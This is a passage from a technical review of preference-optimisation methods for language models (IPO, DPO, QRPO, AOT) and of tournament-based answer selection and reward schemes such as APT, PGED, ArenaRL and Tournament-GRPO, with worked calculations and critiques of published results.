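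IPO can learn from recorded pairs without generating new answers. For each pair, let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers y to y′. The loss on that pair, averaged over their labels, is smallest when training has raised the log-probability of y relative to that of y′ by (p − 0.5)/β. It can be impossible to meet these targets for all pairs at once, for example when most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If both answers in each pair come from the same pool, the least-squares compromise changes each answer's log-probability by its win rate divided by β, plus a constant.

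For the same pair, the DPO loss is smallest at ln(p/(1 − p))/β. This value is moderate when p is 0.6 but infinite when p is 1, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. DPO can therefore keep widening the gap between the two answers with little restraint from the reference policy, while IPO stops at 0.5/β. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL penalty, whereas IPO's reward is a preference probability, which can't exceed 1. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to this kind of overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

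A drawback of the fixed margin is that a model can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected answer a higher probability, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves. With β = 0.1, the margin is 5 nats, so perfect training multiplies the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's by about 148. If the reference policy made the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, it would still be nearly 7 times as likely after training. Ratios that large are not unusual for long answers, whose probabilities are products of hundreds of token probabilities.

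The loss also controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. *Preference as Reward* notes that this doesn't keep either one close to its value under the reference policy. If training halves both, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has compared.

IPO's result also depends on which opponents each answer is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's solution as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling strategy and the reference policy, which separates the effects of the last two. In the split example, the sampling strategy determines whether training favours A or B, and the reference policy determines how likely each answer was before training.

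### Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

DPO and IPO train on pairs partly to avoid computing the partition function Z, which appears in the exact solution of KL-penalised training. Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two of them. To train on single answers, a developer needs the value of Z. With an ordinary reward, estimating it means averaging e^(r/β) over the reference policy's answers, and a few rare high scores dominate the average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that a usable estimate takes around 10^40 samples per prompt if the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1.

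Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward with its quantile, for which Z has the formula given earlier. The loss for a single answer is

[Q(y) − β · ln Z − β · ln(policy(y) / reference policy(y))]²

Each answer now has its own target probability. With β = 0.1, β · ln Z is about 0.77, so training raises an answer's probability only if the answer ranks in the top 23% of the reference policy's output. With β = 0.01, the answer has to rank in the top 5%.

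Before training, the developer samples a few reference answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. The estimated quantile of a training answer is the share of these scores that its own score equals or exceeds. This estimate has a standard deviation of √(Q(1 − Q)/n), where Q is the true quantile and n is the number of reference answers. When Q is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.30 with one reference answer and 0.07 with twenty.

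Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO. REBEL fits the difference between two answers' rewards, and SimPO is related to DPO but corrects for length. They trained 225 models per method, starting from versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B and using prompts from the Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback datasets. The training signal for all four methods came from the same reward model, ArmoRM. The table gives length-controlled win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges answers against those of a fixed baseline model.

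| Starting model and dataset | QRPO | SimPO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 46.3 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 47.0 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 44.0 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |

QRPO is ahead on Llama, but on Mistral it leads SimPO by only 0.4 points on one dataset and ties it on the other. Without the length correction, DPO beats QRPO on Mistral with both datasets, 49.8% to 46.6% and 39.0% to 36.7%. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, QRPO raised the Llama model's average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO reached 30.2%, REBEL 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%.

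The policies also differed in how much they favoured long answers. ArmoRM's training had included a correction for this bias. DPO and SimPO learned only from which answer ArmoRM scored higher, and their policies still favoured long answers. The policies from QRPO and REBEL did so much less. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that converting the scores to preferences loses the correction.

These results are hard to attribute to quantiles themselves, because QRPO differs from REBEL both in using quantiles and in training on single answers, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The Magpie-Air experiments also used only one reference answer per prompt, so the estimated quantile was either 0 or 1 and showed only whether the training answer scored at least as high as that reference answer. One reference answer was enough because the training answers came from a stronger model and most already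 ranked near the top. When the training answers came from the reference policy, using more reference answers steadily improved the result.

Quantiles become less informative as the policy improves. If every answer the model now gives would have been in the top 1% before training, all their quantiles lie between 0.99 and 1. With β = 0.1, training then raises the probability of the best answer relative to the worst by a factor of at most about 1.1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest making the improved policy the new reference and repeating the process, which spreads the quantiles out again.

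The framework also lets a developer transform the quantile. If the reward is ln Q instead of Q, the solution is exactly the best-of-N distribution with N = 1/β + 1, so a model can learn to match best-of-N with a single attempt. In preliminary tests, this version did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

### Training for the best of several answers

If a user or program will check several answers and keep the best, only one needs to be good. A suitable objective is then max@k, the expected reward of the best of k answers. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) study max@k in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* as a remedy for sharpening, in which training concentrates a model on solutions it already finds easily. Sharpening improves the first attempt but narrows the range of problems the model can solve in many attempts.

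With ordinary rewards, the best policy for max@k has no explicit formula, because each answer's value depends on what else the policy is likely to produce. With quantile rewards, it has one. The solution multiplies an answer's probability by

C + z^k / β

where z is the answer's quantile among the trained policy's own answers, and the constant C makes the probabilities sum to 1. With k = 1, this is exponential tilting. At β = 0.21, tilting leaves the worst answers 4% of their original probability, while the solution for k = 4 leaves them 63%. The k = 4 policy also moves much less, by 0.20 nats against 0.62. If each policy then gets four attempts, the best answer has an expected quantile of 0.92 for k = 4 and 0.95 for k = 1, compared with 0.80 for the reference policy. Most of the gain therefore comes at a third of the divergence.

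Matrenok, Menet and colleagues tested the quantile version by training Qwen3-4B-Base on LeetCode problems and evaluating it on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks. Training with k = 1 typically gave the largest improvement on a single attempt, but the untrained model caught up as the number of attempts grew. Models trained with k = 2 or 4 gained slightly less on one attempt but did better over many. The formula is exact only when no two answers tie, but programs often pass the same share of tests, so they used it as an approximation.

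With raw rewards, max@k puts more pressure on hard prompts, where a good answer is rare. The quantile version loses this advantage. Without ties, quantiles have the same distribution for every prompt, so C depends only on k and β. The method can still preserve variety within each prompt, but it can't shift effort from easy prompts to hard ones.

### Comparing whole reward distributions

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) presents Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), a method that uses the log-ratio in DPO's implicit reward. DPO tries to make this log-ratio higher for the chosen answer in each pair than for the rejected one. AOT instead compares all the chosen answers with all the rejected ones, and tries to make every quantile of the log-ratio higher in the chosen group than in the rejected group, a relation called first-order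 stochastic dominance.

In each training batch, AOT only has to sort the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately, match them by rank, lowest with lowest, and apply a logistic loss to each matched difference. The chosen and rejected answers don't have to share a prompt, so the method works on data that only labels individual answers as good or bad.

The chosen answers can dominate the rejected ones as a group even when some pairs are in the wrong order. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-ratio of 1 and the rejected answer 2 on one prompt, and on another prompt they have 3 and 0. DPO would correct the first pair. AOT sorts each group first, so it compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, and the chosen answers are ahead both times.

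Even so, AOT did well in Melnyk and colleagues' tests. They trained Merlinite-7B on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4 judge the results on AlpacaEval. AOT scored 31.3% in its unpaired form and 29.9% in a paired form, against 27.7% for IPO, 27.4% for DPO and 17.1% for the starting model. On six other benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning, no method led consistently. IPO and DPO nearly tied on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the theoretical problem with DPO's unlimited margins mattered little on this dataset.

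### When average reward and win rate disagree

A policy can have the higher average reward and the lower win rate even if Bradley-Terry describes every preference perfectly. Suppose one policy always gives an answer that scores 0. A second gives an answer scoring +10 in 40% of cases and one scoring −3 in the other 60%. Its average reward is

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−3) = 2.2

and its win rate against the first policy is

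0.4 × σ(10) + 0.6 × σ(−3) ≈ 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.047 ≈ 0.43

A developer who maximises average reward would choose the second policy, although annotators would prefer the first policy's answer 57% of the time. The logistic function is nearly flat at high scores, so an answer scoring +10 wins only slightly more often than one scoring +5, but it adds twice as much to the average.

The two measures can conflict only when something restricts the developer's choice of policy. Without restrictions, always giving the highest-scoring answer is best by both. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three answers that score 0, 2.20 and 0.69, where the policy must give the first twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two answers yields the highest average reward, 0.73. Always giving the third answer averages 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons with the mixture. Real training also restricts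 the policy, for example through the KL penalty and the model's limited capacity.

Which measure is better depends on what the scores mean. If +10 means the answer solves the user's problem and −3 means it is mildly annoying, the second policy may well be worth having. But under Bradley-Terry, a score of +10 means only that almost everyone prefers the answer to one scoring 0, and the difference between the two answers may be trivial.

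### What a quantile leaves out

Quantiles rank answers but don't measure how far apart they are in quality. Four answers that differ only in style get the same quantiles as four answers where the worst is dangerous, so training shifts probability by the same amount on both prompts. This uniformity is useful in practice because a given value of β has the same meaning on every prompt. A developer can reshape the quantiles, for instance into a bell curve that spreads out the extremes, but every prompt then gets the same curve, including those where little is at stake.

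A quantile doesn't show whether all the sampled answers are bad. The best of a hundred dangerous answers still ranks near the top, so training on quantiles makes the model more likely to give that answer. Bradley-Terry scores have a similar weakness because their zero point is arbitrary. Ratings and software tests can show that every answer failed, but converting their results to quantiles loses that information.

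Ties can make this worse. Suppose every program the reference policy writes for a LeetCode problem fails every test. Another program that fails them all scores as well as every program in the reference sample, so its quantile is 1. With β = 0.1, this is above the threshold of 0.77, so QRPO's standard formula raises the failing program's probability. Matrenok and colleagues also derive a version for rewards with only a few possible values, which estimates Z from the observed scores. On this problem, that version would aim to leave the program's probability unchanged.

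## Tournaments and rankings among sampled answers

A pairwise judge compares two answers at a time and doesn't score them individually. To return one of N sampled answers, a developer therefore needs a rule for selecting it from these comparisons. Tournaments provide several such rules, which differ in how many comparisons they need and how much the judge's mistakes affect the result.

### Knockouts, round robins and schemes in between

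In a knockout, answers are compared in pairs, the winners go on to the next round, and the developer returns the last one left. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so a knockout among N answers takes N − 1 comparisons. For 16 answers, that means 15 comparisons over four rounds.

The weakness of a knockout tournament is that one wrong verdict eliminates an answer. If the best answer wins each match with probability 0.8, it wins a four-round tournament of 16 answers with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41, and a six-round tournament of 64 answers with probability 0.8⁶ = 0.26. The loss in quality may be small, because an answer that beats the best one is often nearly as good.

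Asking the judge several times per match helps if its mistakes are independent. A majority of five verdicts is then right 94% of the time, and the best of 16 answers wins the tournament 79% of the time. This takes 75 judge calls. But a model judge tends to repeat its mistakes when given the same pair again, so the gain is usually smaller.

A round robin compares every pair and returns the answer with the most wins, which is the one with the highest Copeland score under the judge's verdicts. This takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 120 for 16 answers. A single wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer from a knockout, but here it only removes one win. If the best answer wins each match with probability 0.8 and the others are evenly matched, it finishes first about three-quarters of the time. A knockout with five independent verdicts per match does at least as well with only 75 comparisons.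 The round robin's advantage is that its extra verdicts come from new pairs, so it doesn't depend on repeated verdicts about the same pair being independent.

Several schemes fall between the two. Anchor ranking compares every answer with one fixed answer. A seeded knockout starts with these comparisons, then uses the results to keep strong answers apart in the early rounds. Double elimination removes an answer after its second loss. A Swiss tournament runs a fixed number of rounds and pairs answers with the same record so far.

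| Scheme | Comparisons | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Anchor ranking | N − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Seeded knockout | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2 or 2N − 1 | 14–15 | 30–31 |
| Swiss | (N/2) · log₂ N | 12 | 32 |
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |

Many model judges are biased towards the first answer shown, or towards the second. Developers often show each pair in both orders to cancel this bias, which doubles every figure in the table.

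### When counting wins must return an acceptable answer

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, prove a guarantee for round robins. Suppose every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable, and the sample contains at least one acceptable answer. If the judge prefers the acceptable answer whenever it compares an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one, the answer with the most wins is acceptable.

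For the proof, let B be the number of unacceptable answers. Every acceptable answer beats all B of them, so it has at least B wins. An unacceptable answer can beat only other unacceptable ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins. Therefore no unacceptable answer can finish first or tie for first.

The lemma holds whatever the judge decides between two acceptable answers or between two unacceptable ones, even if those verdicts form a cycle. But it requires a fact about which answers are acceptable, so it doesn't apply where annotators disagree about that, as the two groups in the split example may.

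A knockout gives the same guarantee with only N − 1 comparisons, since an acceptable answer can lose only to another acceptable one. The round robin's extra comparisons help when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge gets e of the mixed pairs wrong. Even if every mistake favours the same unacceptable answer, that answer has at most B − 1 + e wins. The acceptable answers also play each other, so they average B + (G − 1)/2 − e/G wins, and at least one of them has at least that many. This average is higher than B − 1 + e whenever e is less than G/2, so an acceptable answer still finishes first. If 8 of 16 answers are acceptable, for example, the round robin tolerates any three mistakes. In a knockout, a single mistake can make an unacceptable answer the winner, for example if it comes in a final against an acceptable one.

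Hanneke and colleagues build a full selection procedure on the lemma. If the reference policy gives an acceptable answer with probability at least γ, and the developer will tolerate failure with probability ε, then (1/γ) · ln(2/ε) samples are enough to include an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − ε/2. The remaining ε/2 covers the judge's mistakes over all the pairs. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the procedure needs 37 answers and 666 comparisons, and at most about 1 in 27,000 random pairs can be a mixed pair that the judge gets wrong. No current model judge is close to that on hard questions. But the bound is for the worst case, and a tournament can do well with a much weaker judge.

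Hanneke and colleagues also describe a case where ordering answers is easy but learning a pass/fail score is not. Every prompt has the same list of answers in the same order of quality, but the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls in a different, unpredictable place for each prompt. Knowing the order is enough to pick the better of two answers. A pass/fail score learned from other prompts can't predict where the line falls, so it often passes both answers or fails both. They leave open whether a real-valued score would succeed. Such a score could represent the order, so the case is evidence against pass/fail rewards but not against Bradley-Terry rewards, which are real-valued.

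### How the bracket decides a cycle

In the cycle example, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In a knockout with three answers, one gets a bye and goes straight to the final. If the judge always picks the answer the majority prefers, the knockout goes as follows.

| Answer with the bye | First match | Final | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B | A |
| B | C beats A | B beats C | B |
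| C | A beats B | C beats A | C |

When preferences among three answers form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), the answer with the bye always wins a knockout tournament, so whoever draws up the bracket chooses the winner. Drawing the bracket at random gives each answer a one-in-three chance. A round robin ends in a three-way tie.

A judge can also behave like a different randomly chosen annotator in each match. The bye then improves an answer's chances but doesn't guarantee that it wins. A wins 60% of the time when it has the bye, B 46.5% and C 50.5%. Over random brackets, A wins 41% of the time, C 31.5% and B 27.5%, which is the order of their Borda scores.

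The type of judge matters in the split example too. With a majority judge, A wins any bracket because it beats both B and C. If a randomly chosen annotator judges each match and the bracket is random, B wins 48% of the time, A 44% and C 8%. So even with a tournament, the choice between A and B depends on whether the judge reports the majority's preference or reproduces the split.

### Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments

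In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) test knockout tournaments on answers that can be checked objectively. Their method, APT, samples eight solutions. In each match, five prompted models called verifiers compare two solutions. Each verifier judges a different aspect, such as logical soundness, domain knowledge or the number of mistakes. It judges the pair in both orders and can abstain. If its two verdicts conflict, APT assigns its vote at random. The solution with more votes advances.

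The tests used two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and HMMT), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and two chess tasks. In one, the model had to complete a legal move, and in the other it had to find a strong move, which a chess engine valued in pawns. The table gives the results, in percent except for the last column, with GPT-5.2 writing the solutions and GPT-5 mini judging them.

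| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Legal move | Strong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 | 1.87 |
| Fitted reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 | 1.67 |
| Separate approvals by aspect | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 | 1.86 |
| Knockout, one general question asked five times | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 | 1.52 |
| APT | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 | 1.98 |

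"Separate approvals" uses the same five verifiers, but each one approves or rejects one solution at a time, and the solution with the most approvals wins. APT beat this method on all five tasks. Guan and Du also tested solutions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small open model Qwen3-8B, and APT came first in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. They calculated confidence intervals for the two larger models, and the interval for APT's lead over separate approvals was entirely above zero in seven of the ten combinations.

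Most of APT's gain seems to come from combining comparisons with varied questions. When the judge was asked only which solution was better, the knockout did worse than separate approvals on every task in the table. Asking that question five times instead of once raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.2 points across the two larger models that wrote solutions, as one would expect from a judge that repeats its mistakes.

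The reward model in these tests is Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on preference data. APT beat it in all 15 combinations, but the comparison was uneven. The verifiers could reason through each problem before voting, while the reward model had to produce a score immediately, and its general preference training didn't target competition mathematics or chess. Guan and Du also report no confidence intervals for this comparison. The plainer knockout, with one general question, beat the reward model in only three of the ten cases with the larger writers, tied in one and lost in six. The experiment shows that five specialised verifiers can outperform a small general reward model, but it gives little evidence that pairwise judging in itself does.

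APT also takes a lot of compute. Eight solutions require seven matches, and five verifiers judge each match in both orders, which makes 70 calls with two solutions each. Separate approvals take 40 calls with one solution each, and the reward model takes only eight scoring passes. When the solutions are much longer than the problem, APT's verifiers process about 3.5 times as much text as separate approvals do. APT's three rounds also have to run one after another.

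Guan and Du conclude that the type of tournament barely matters, and most of their results support this. The verifiers' majority preferred the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. Samples often contain several correct solutions, so the knockout does better than the 41% calculation suggests. Redrawing the bracket usually moved the accuracy by only a few points. But a few points can matter, since GPT-5.2's average on HMMT over five random brackets was 38.1%, only 1.5 points above separate approvals.

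Their one full round robin also complicates the conclusion, because it picked correct solutions more often than the knockout did. On the legal-move task with GPT-5.2, a randomly chosen solution was correct 57.3% of the time, and 80% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the eight. The knockout picked a correct solution 70% of the time and the round robin 75.7%. The knockout therefore achieved 56% of the possible improvement over random choice and the round robin 81%, but the round robin used four times as many comparisons.

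Named aspects also let a developer change what the tournament favours without training anything. Adding a sixth verifier for conciseness, with three votes, shortened the selected AIME solutions by 13% with Gemini and 16% with GPT-5.2. Across the mathematics tests, this kind of steering reduced the number of correct answers by at most three per set.

### Removing cycles from a preference graph

In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues present Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED), which uses every pairwise verdict but removes contradictions before choosing an answer. Each judge's verdicts form a graph, with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. PGED adds up the graphs from several judges, so an arrow's weight is the number of wins it represents. It then removes arrows until no cycle remains,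 keeping the total weight removed as low as it can, and ranks each answer by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows.

Finding the set of arrows with the smallest total weight to remove is computationally hard, so PGED uses a heuristic. It puts answers that beat no other answer at the bottom of the order and answers that no other answer beats at the top. When neither kind is left, it places the answer with the largest surplus of wins over losses next from the top. After ordering all the answers, it deletes every arrow that points upwards.

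In the cycle example, with the preference probabilities as weights, A has the largest surplus and ranks first, followed by B and then C. This ranking is also the exact solution, because it overrides only the narrowest of the three majorities.

The shortcut can change the winner. If the 100 annotators in the split example are the judges, the exact solution is A, B, C, which removes 80 votes. The shortcut puts B first because its surplus of wins over losses is 80, against 40 for A, and it ends with B, A, C, which removes 100 votes. Ranking by this surplus gives the same order as the Borda ranking, so the shortcut can miss a Condorcet winner, which the exact method always ranks first.

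Hu and colleagues tested PGED on ten answers per question from Qwen2-72B. The tasks were programming (HumanEval), general instructions (AlpacaEval), mathematics (MATH and GSM8k) and assistant tasks (GAIA). Three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, judged the answers. The baselines included Bradley-Terry and Elo, which updates ratings after each match. Both used Qwen2-72B as the only judge.

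| Method | Judges | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | MATH | GSM8k | GAIA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | Qwen2-72B | 62.2 | 31.3 | 75.0 | 87.2 | 12.4 | 53.6 |
| Bradley-Terry | Qwen2-72B | 62.8 | 32.9 | 75.0 | 86.6 | 12.1 | 53.9 |
| Cycle removal | Qwen2-72B | 68.9 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 87.5 | 12.3 | 55.0 |
| PGED without cycle removal | Three small models | 69.3 | 31.0 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 12.7 | 54.9 |
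| PGED | Three small models | 71.9 | 33.0 | 76.6 | 89.8 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

PGED has the best result on every task, but its lead over Bradley-Terry reflects differences in both method and judges. With Qwen2-72B as the judge for both, removing cycles beats Bradley-Terry by 1.1 points on average. That gain comes entirely from HumanEval, and Bradley-Terry is ahead by an average of 0.1 points on the other four tasks. There is better evidence that several small judges can outperform one large judge, and that removing cycles from their combined verdicts adds about two points.

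Hu and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry baseline's scores afresh to each question's ten answers, so unlike a typical reward model, it never had to score an answer that hadn't been compared. The comparison tests two ways of combining the same verdicts and doesn't show how either would perform against a trained reward model. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 verdicts, or 135 with three judges, while a reward model would need only ten scores.

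PGED also comes with a guarantee. If a true order without cycles exists and each judge independently gets each pair right more than half the time, the chance of failing to recover that order shrinks exponentially as judges are added. But language models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes, so adding judges may help much less than the formula implies.

### Bunched scores and the ArenaRL tournament

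A tournament can also provide the reward for training. Methods such as GRPO sample a group of answers to each prompt and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average, so they need a judge to compare answers within the group. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that scoring answers one at a time is a bad way to make this comparison. As the policy improves, its answers become more alike, and a language model judge gives nearly all of them scores in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The scores also change when the judge scores the same answer again. In their example group, this noise was about as large as the spread between answers.

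GRPO magnifies noise in the scores when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.85 become training signals of −1.4, 0, +1.4 and 0, the same signals that scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would produce. If the noise and the true differences are both normally distributed with equal spread, a single round of scoring puts two answers in the wrong order a quarter of the time.

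Like GOPO, ArenaRL replaces the scores with equally spaced ranks, but it takes the ranks from a tournament instead of a reward model. The best answer gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0. These rewards are quantiles within the current policy's sample, so they stay evenly spaced as the policy improves, while quantiles against a fixed reference policy bunch up near 1.

However, ranks also magnify noise. If all the answers in a group are equally good, one still gets 1 and another gets 0. The case for ArenaRL therefore depends on the comparisons being more accurate than the scores, which equal spacing does not ensure.

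The judge in ArenaRL reads two attempts at a task, including the reasoning and tool use, and scores both against a rubric. It scores each pair twice, swapping the order, and the attempt with the higher total wins. For the seeded knockout, the policy generates one attempt, the anchor, by always choosing the most likely next token, and samples the others at random. The judge compares each of the others with the anchor to produce a provisional ranking, which sets the seeds. The bracket pairs the highest seed with the lowest. An attempt's final rank depends on how far it gets, and average scores break ties between attempts eliminated in the same round.

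Seeding matters more for training than for picking the best attempt, because training uses the whole ranking. In a random bracket of 16, the second-best attempt lands in the same half as the best one 7 times in 15. It is then eliminated before the final, even with a perfect judge.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on travel-planning tasks, using groups of eight sampled answers. They report how often two judge models preferred its plans to those of a strong proprietary model.

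| Source of the ranking | Comparisons per group | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 |
| Anchor ranking | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9 |

The seeded knockout nearly matched the round robin with half the comparisons. With groups of 16, it reached 41.8%, while GRPO and a related method, GSPO, which score each answer separately, reached 16.4% and 17.2%. On research tasks, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and the other two won 25.2% each. These research figures cover only the tasks on which a model produced a valid answer, which were 99% of tasks for ArenaRL, 17% for GRPO and 21% for GSPO. The invalid attempts often reached the length limit before finishing.

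These gaps are too large to attribute to ranking alone. ArenaRL's judge received the reasoning and tool use, but the judge for GRPO and GSPO received only the final answer. The evaluation then scored both the reasoning and the answer. One of the two evaluation judges, Qwen3-Max, was also the judge in training, although the automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time.

The writing tasks allow a cleaner comparison because they involve no tools and use public benchmarks. ArenaRL averaged 80.3, against 73.6 for GRPO, 73.0 for GSPO and 72.2 for the model before reinforcement learning. In these benchmarks, language models scored each piece of writing separately. Such scores can therefore distinguish two models when averaged over many prompts, even if they are too noisy to rank a few similar answers to one prompt.

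### Tournament-GRPO

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, compare tournament rewards with scores for single answers and with win rates from a full round robin. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports and used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge for every method. Tournament-GRPO samples eight reports, runs a knockout among them, and repeats it with a new random bracket. A report earns a point for each match it wins. The method then rescales the totals so that the best report in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0. All the methods also give a separate reward for correct formatting.

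Knockout points spread the reward differently from round-robin win rates, so they aren't a way to estimate those win rates with fewer comparisons. With a perfect judge, the eight reports would have win rates of 1, 0.86, 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and 0. Their average knockout points, rescaled to the same range, would be 1, 0.48, 0.33, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. The knockout gives the best report about twice the reward of the second-best, however close they are in quality, because the comparisons are ordinal and the choice of tournament sets the gaps between rewards.

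The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, assigned by the same judge used in training. GDPO normalises the scores for each rubric item separately before combining them.

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| A score per rubric item, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| A score per rubric item, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Round-robin win rate (28 judge calls) | 46.3 | 50.6 |
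| One knockout (7 calls) | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts (14 calls) | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts (21 calls) | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts (28 calls) | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Eight knockouts (56 calls) | 47.0 | 53.8 |

Yang and colleagues also tried groups of four reports with two advancing from each, and the best of these settings scored 55.1 after two epochs. They describe this as 4.52 points above the strongest baseline, but 4.52 is the lead over round-robin win rates. GDPO scored slightly higher than round-robin win rates, and the lead over it is 4.38 points.

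Even that overstates the advantage, because it takes the best of ten tournament settings, each trained only once. The ten average 51.8 after two epochs, about one point above GDPO and the round robin. More knockouts don't consistently help. Three knockouts gave the best result after one epoch but the worst tournament result in the table after two. Four knockouts and the round robin each use 28 judge calls, and they nearly tied after one epoch. Random variation between runs could account for much of this pattern.

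Yang and colleagues ran a more persuasive check by having Qwen3-30B, which was not used in training, evaluate the models after one epoch. Four tournament-trained models scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for round-robin win rates and 33.5 for the best method with separate scores. The differences were much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, where the tournament models scored 51.1 to 52.5, the round robin 51.7 and the best separate-score method 50.6.

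One example shows how unreliable a single knockout can be. After two knockouts, the top report had three points, the score for winning one knockout. The two knockouts must therefore have had different winners, and each winner must have lost its first match in the other knockout. Repeating the knockout averages out some of this luck, but tournament judging is slow. The first epoch took 60 to 73 hours with one to four knockouts and 89 hours with the round robin, compared with an average of 11.5 hours when reports were scored separately.

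Neither ArenaRL nor Tournament-GRPO includes a fitted reward model among its baselines. Where they score answers separately, they prompt a language model to give each a mark, so their results may not carry over to fitted reward models. Zhang and colleagues measured noise as the change in a mark when the judge scores the same answer again, whereas a fitted reward model normally gives an answer the same score every time. It can still rank similar answers wrongly, but its errors are consistent, and policy training can exploit them. A fair test would train a reward model and a pairwise judge from the same base model on the same comparisons, then give both the same amount of compute to rank the same groups of answers.

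## Where preference cycles come from and how common they are

A preference cycle can come from one person who weighs several criteria, from combining the votes of people who are each consistent, from random error in repeated judgements, or from a bias in the model that acts as judge. The source determines what a developer should do about the cycle. Collecting more judgements will remove a cycle that comes from random error, but if annotators really are divided, it will only measure the cycle more precisely.

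### One person with several criteria

Suppose an annotator compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers the one that is better on at least two of them. From best to worst, three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on brevity. The annotator then prefers A to B on accuracy and brevity, B to C on accuracy and clarity, and C to A on clarity and brevity. These preferences form a cycle even though the annotator applied the same sensible rule to every pair.

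Amos Tversky reported the best-known experiment on such cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Students chose between pairs of gambles, each drawn as a wheel with a shaded sector for the chance of winning. The gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the chance rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. A difference of 1/24 is hard to see on a wheel, so between neighbouring gambles the students tended to choose the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles the difference in chance was obvious, and they tended to choose the likelier win. An annotator could treat AI answers the same way, choosing a slightly less accurate but better written answer at each step, then preferring the first answer to the last.

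Tversky chose his eight participants from 18 students because those eight had shown this tendency in a preliminary session. The experiment therefore tested whether such cycles can occur, not how common they are.

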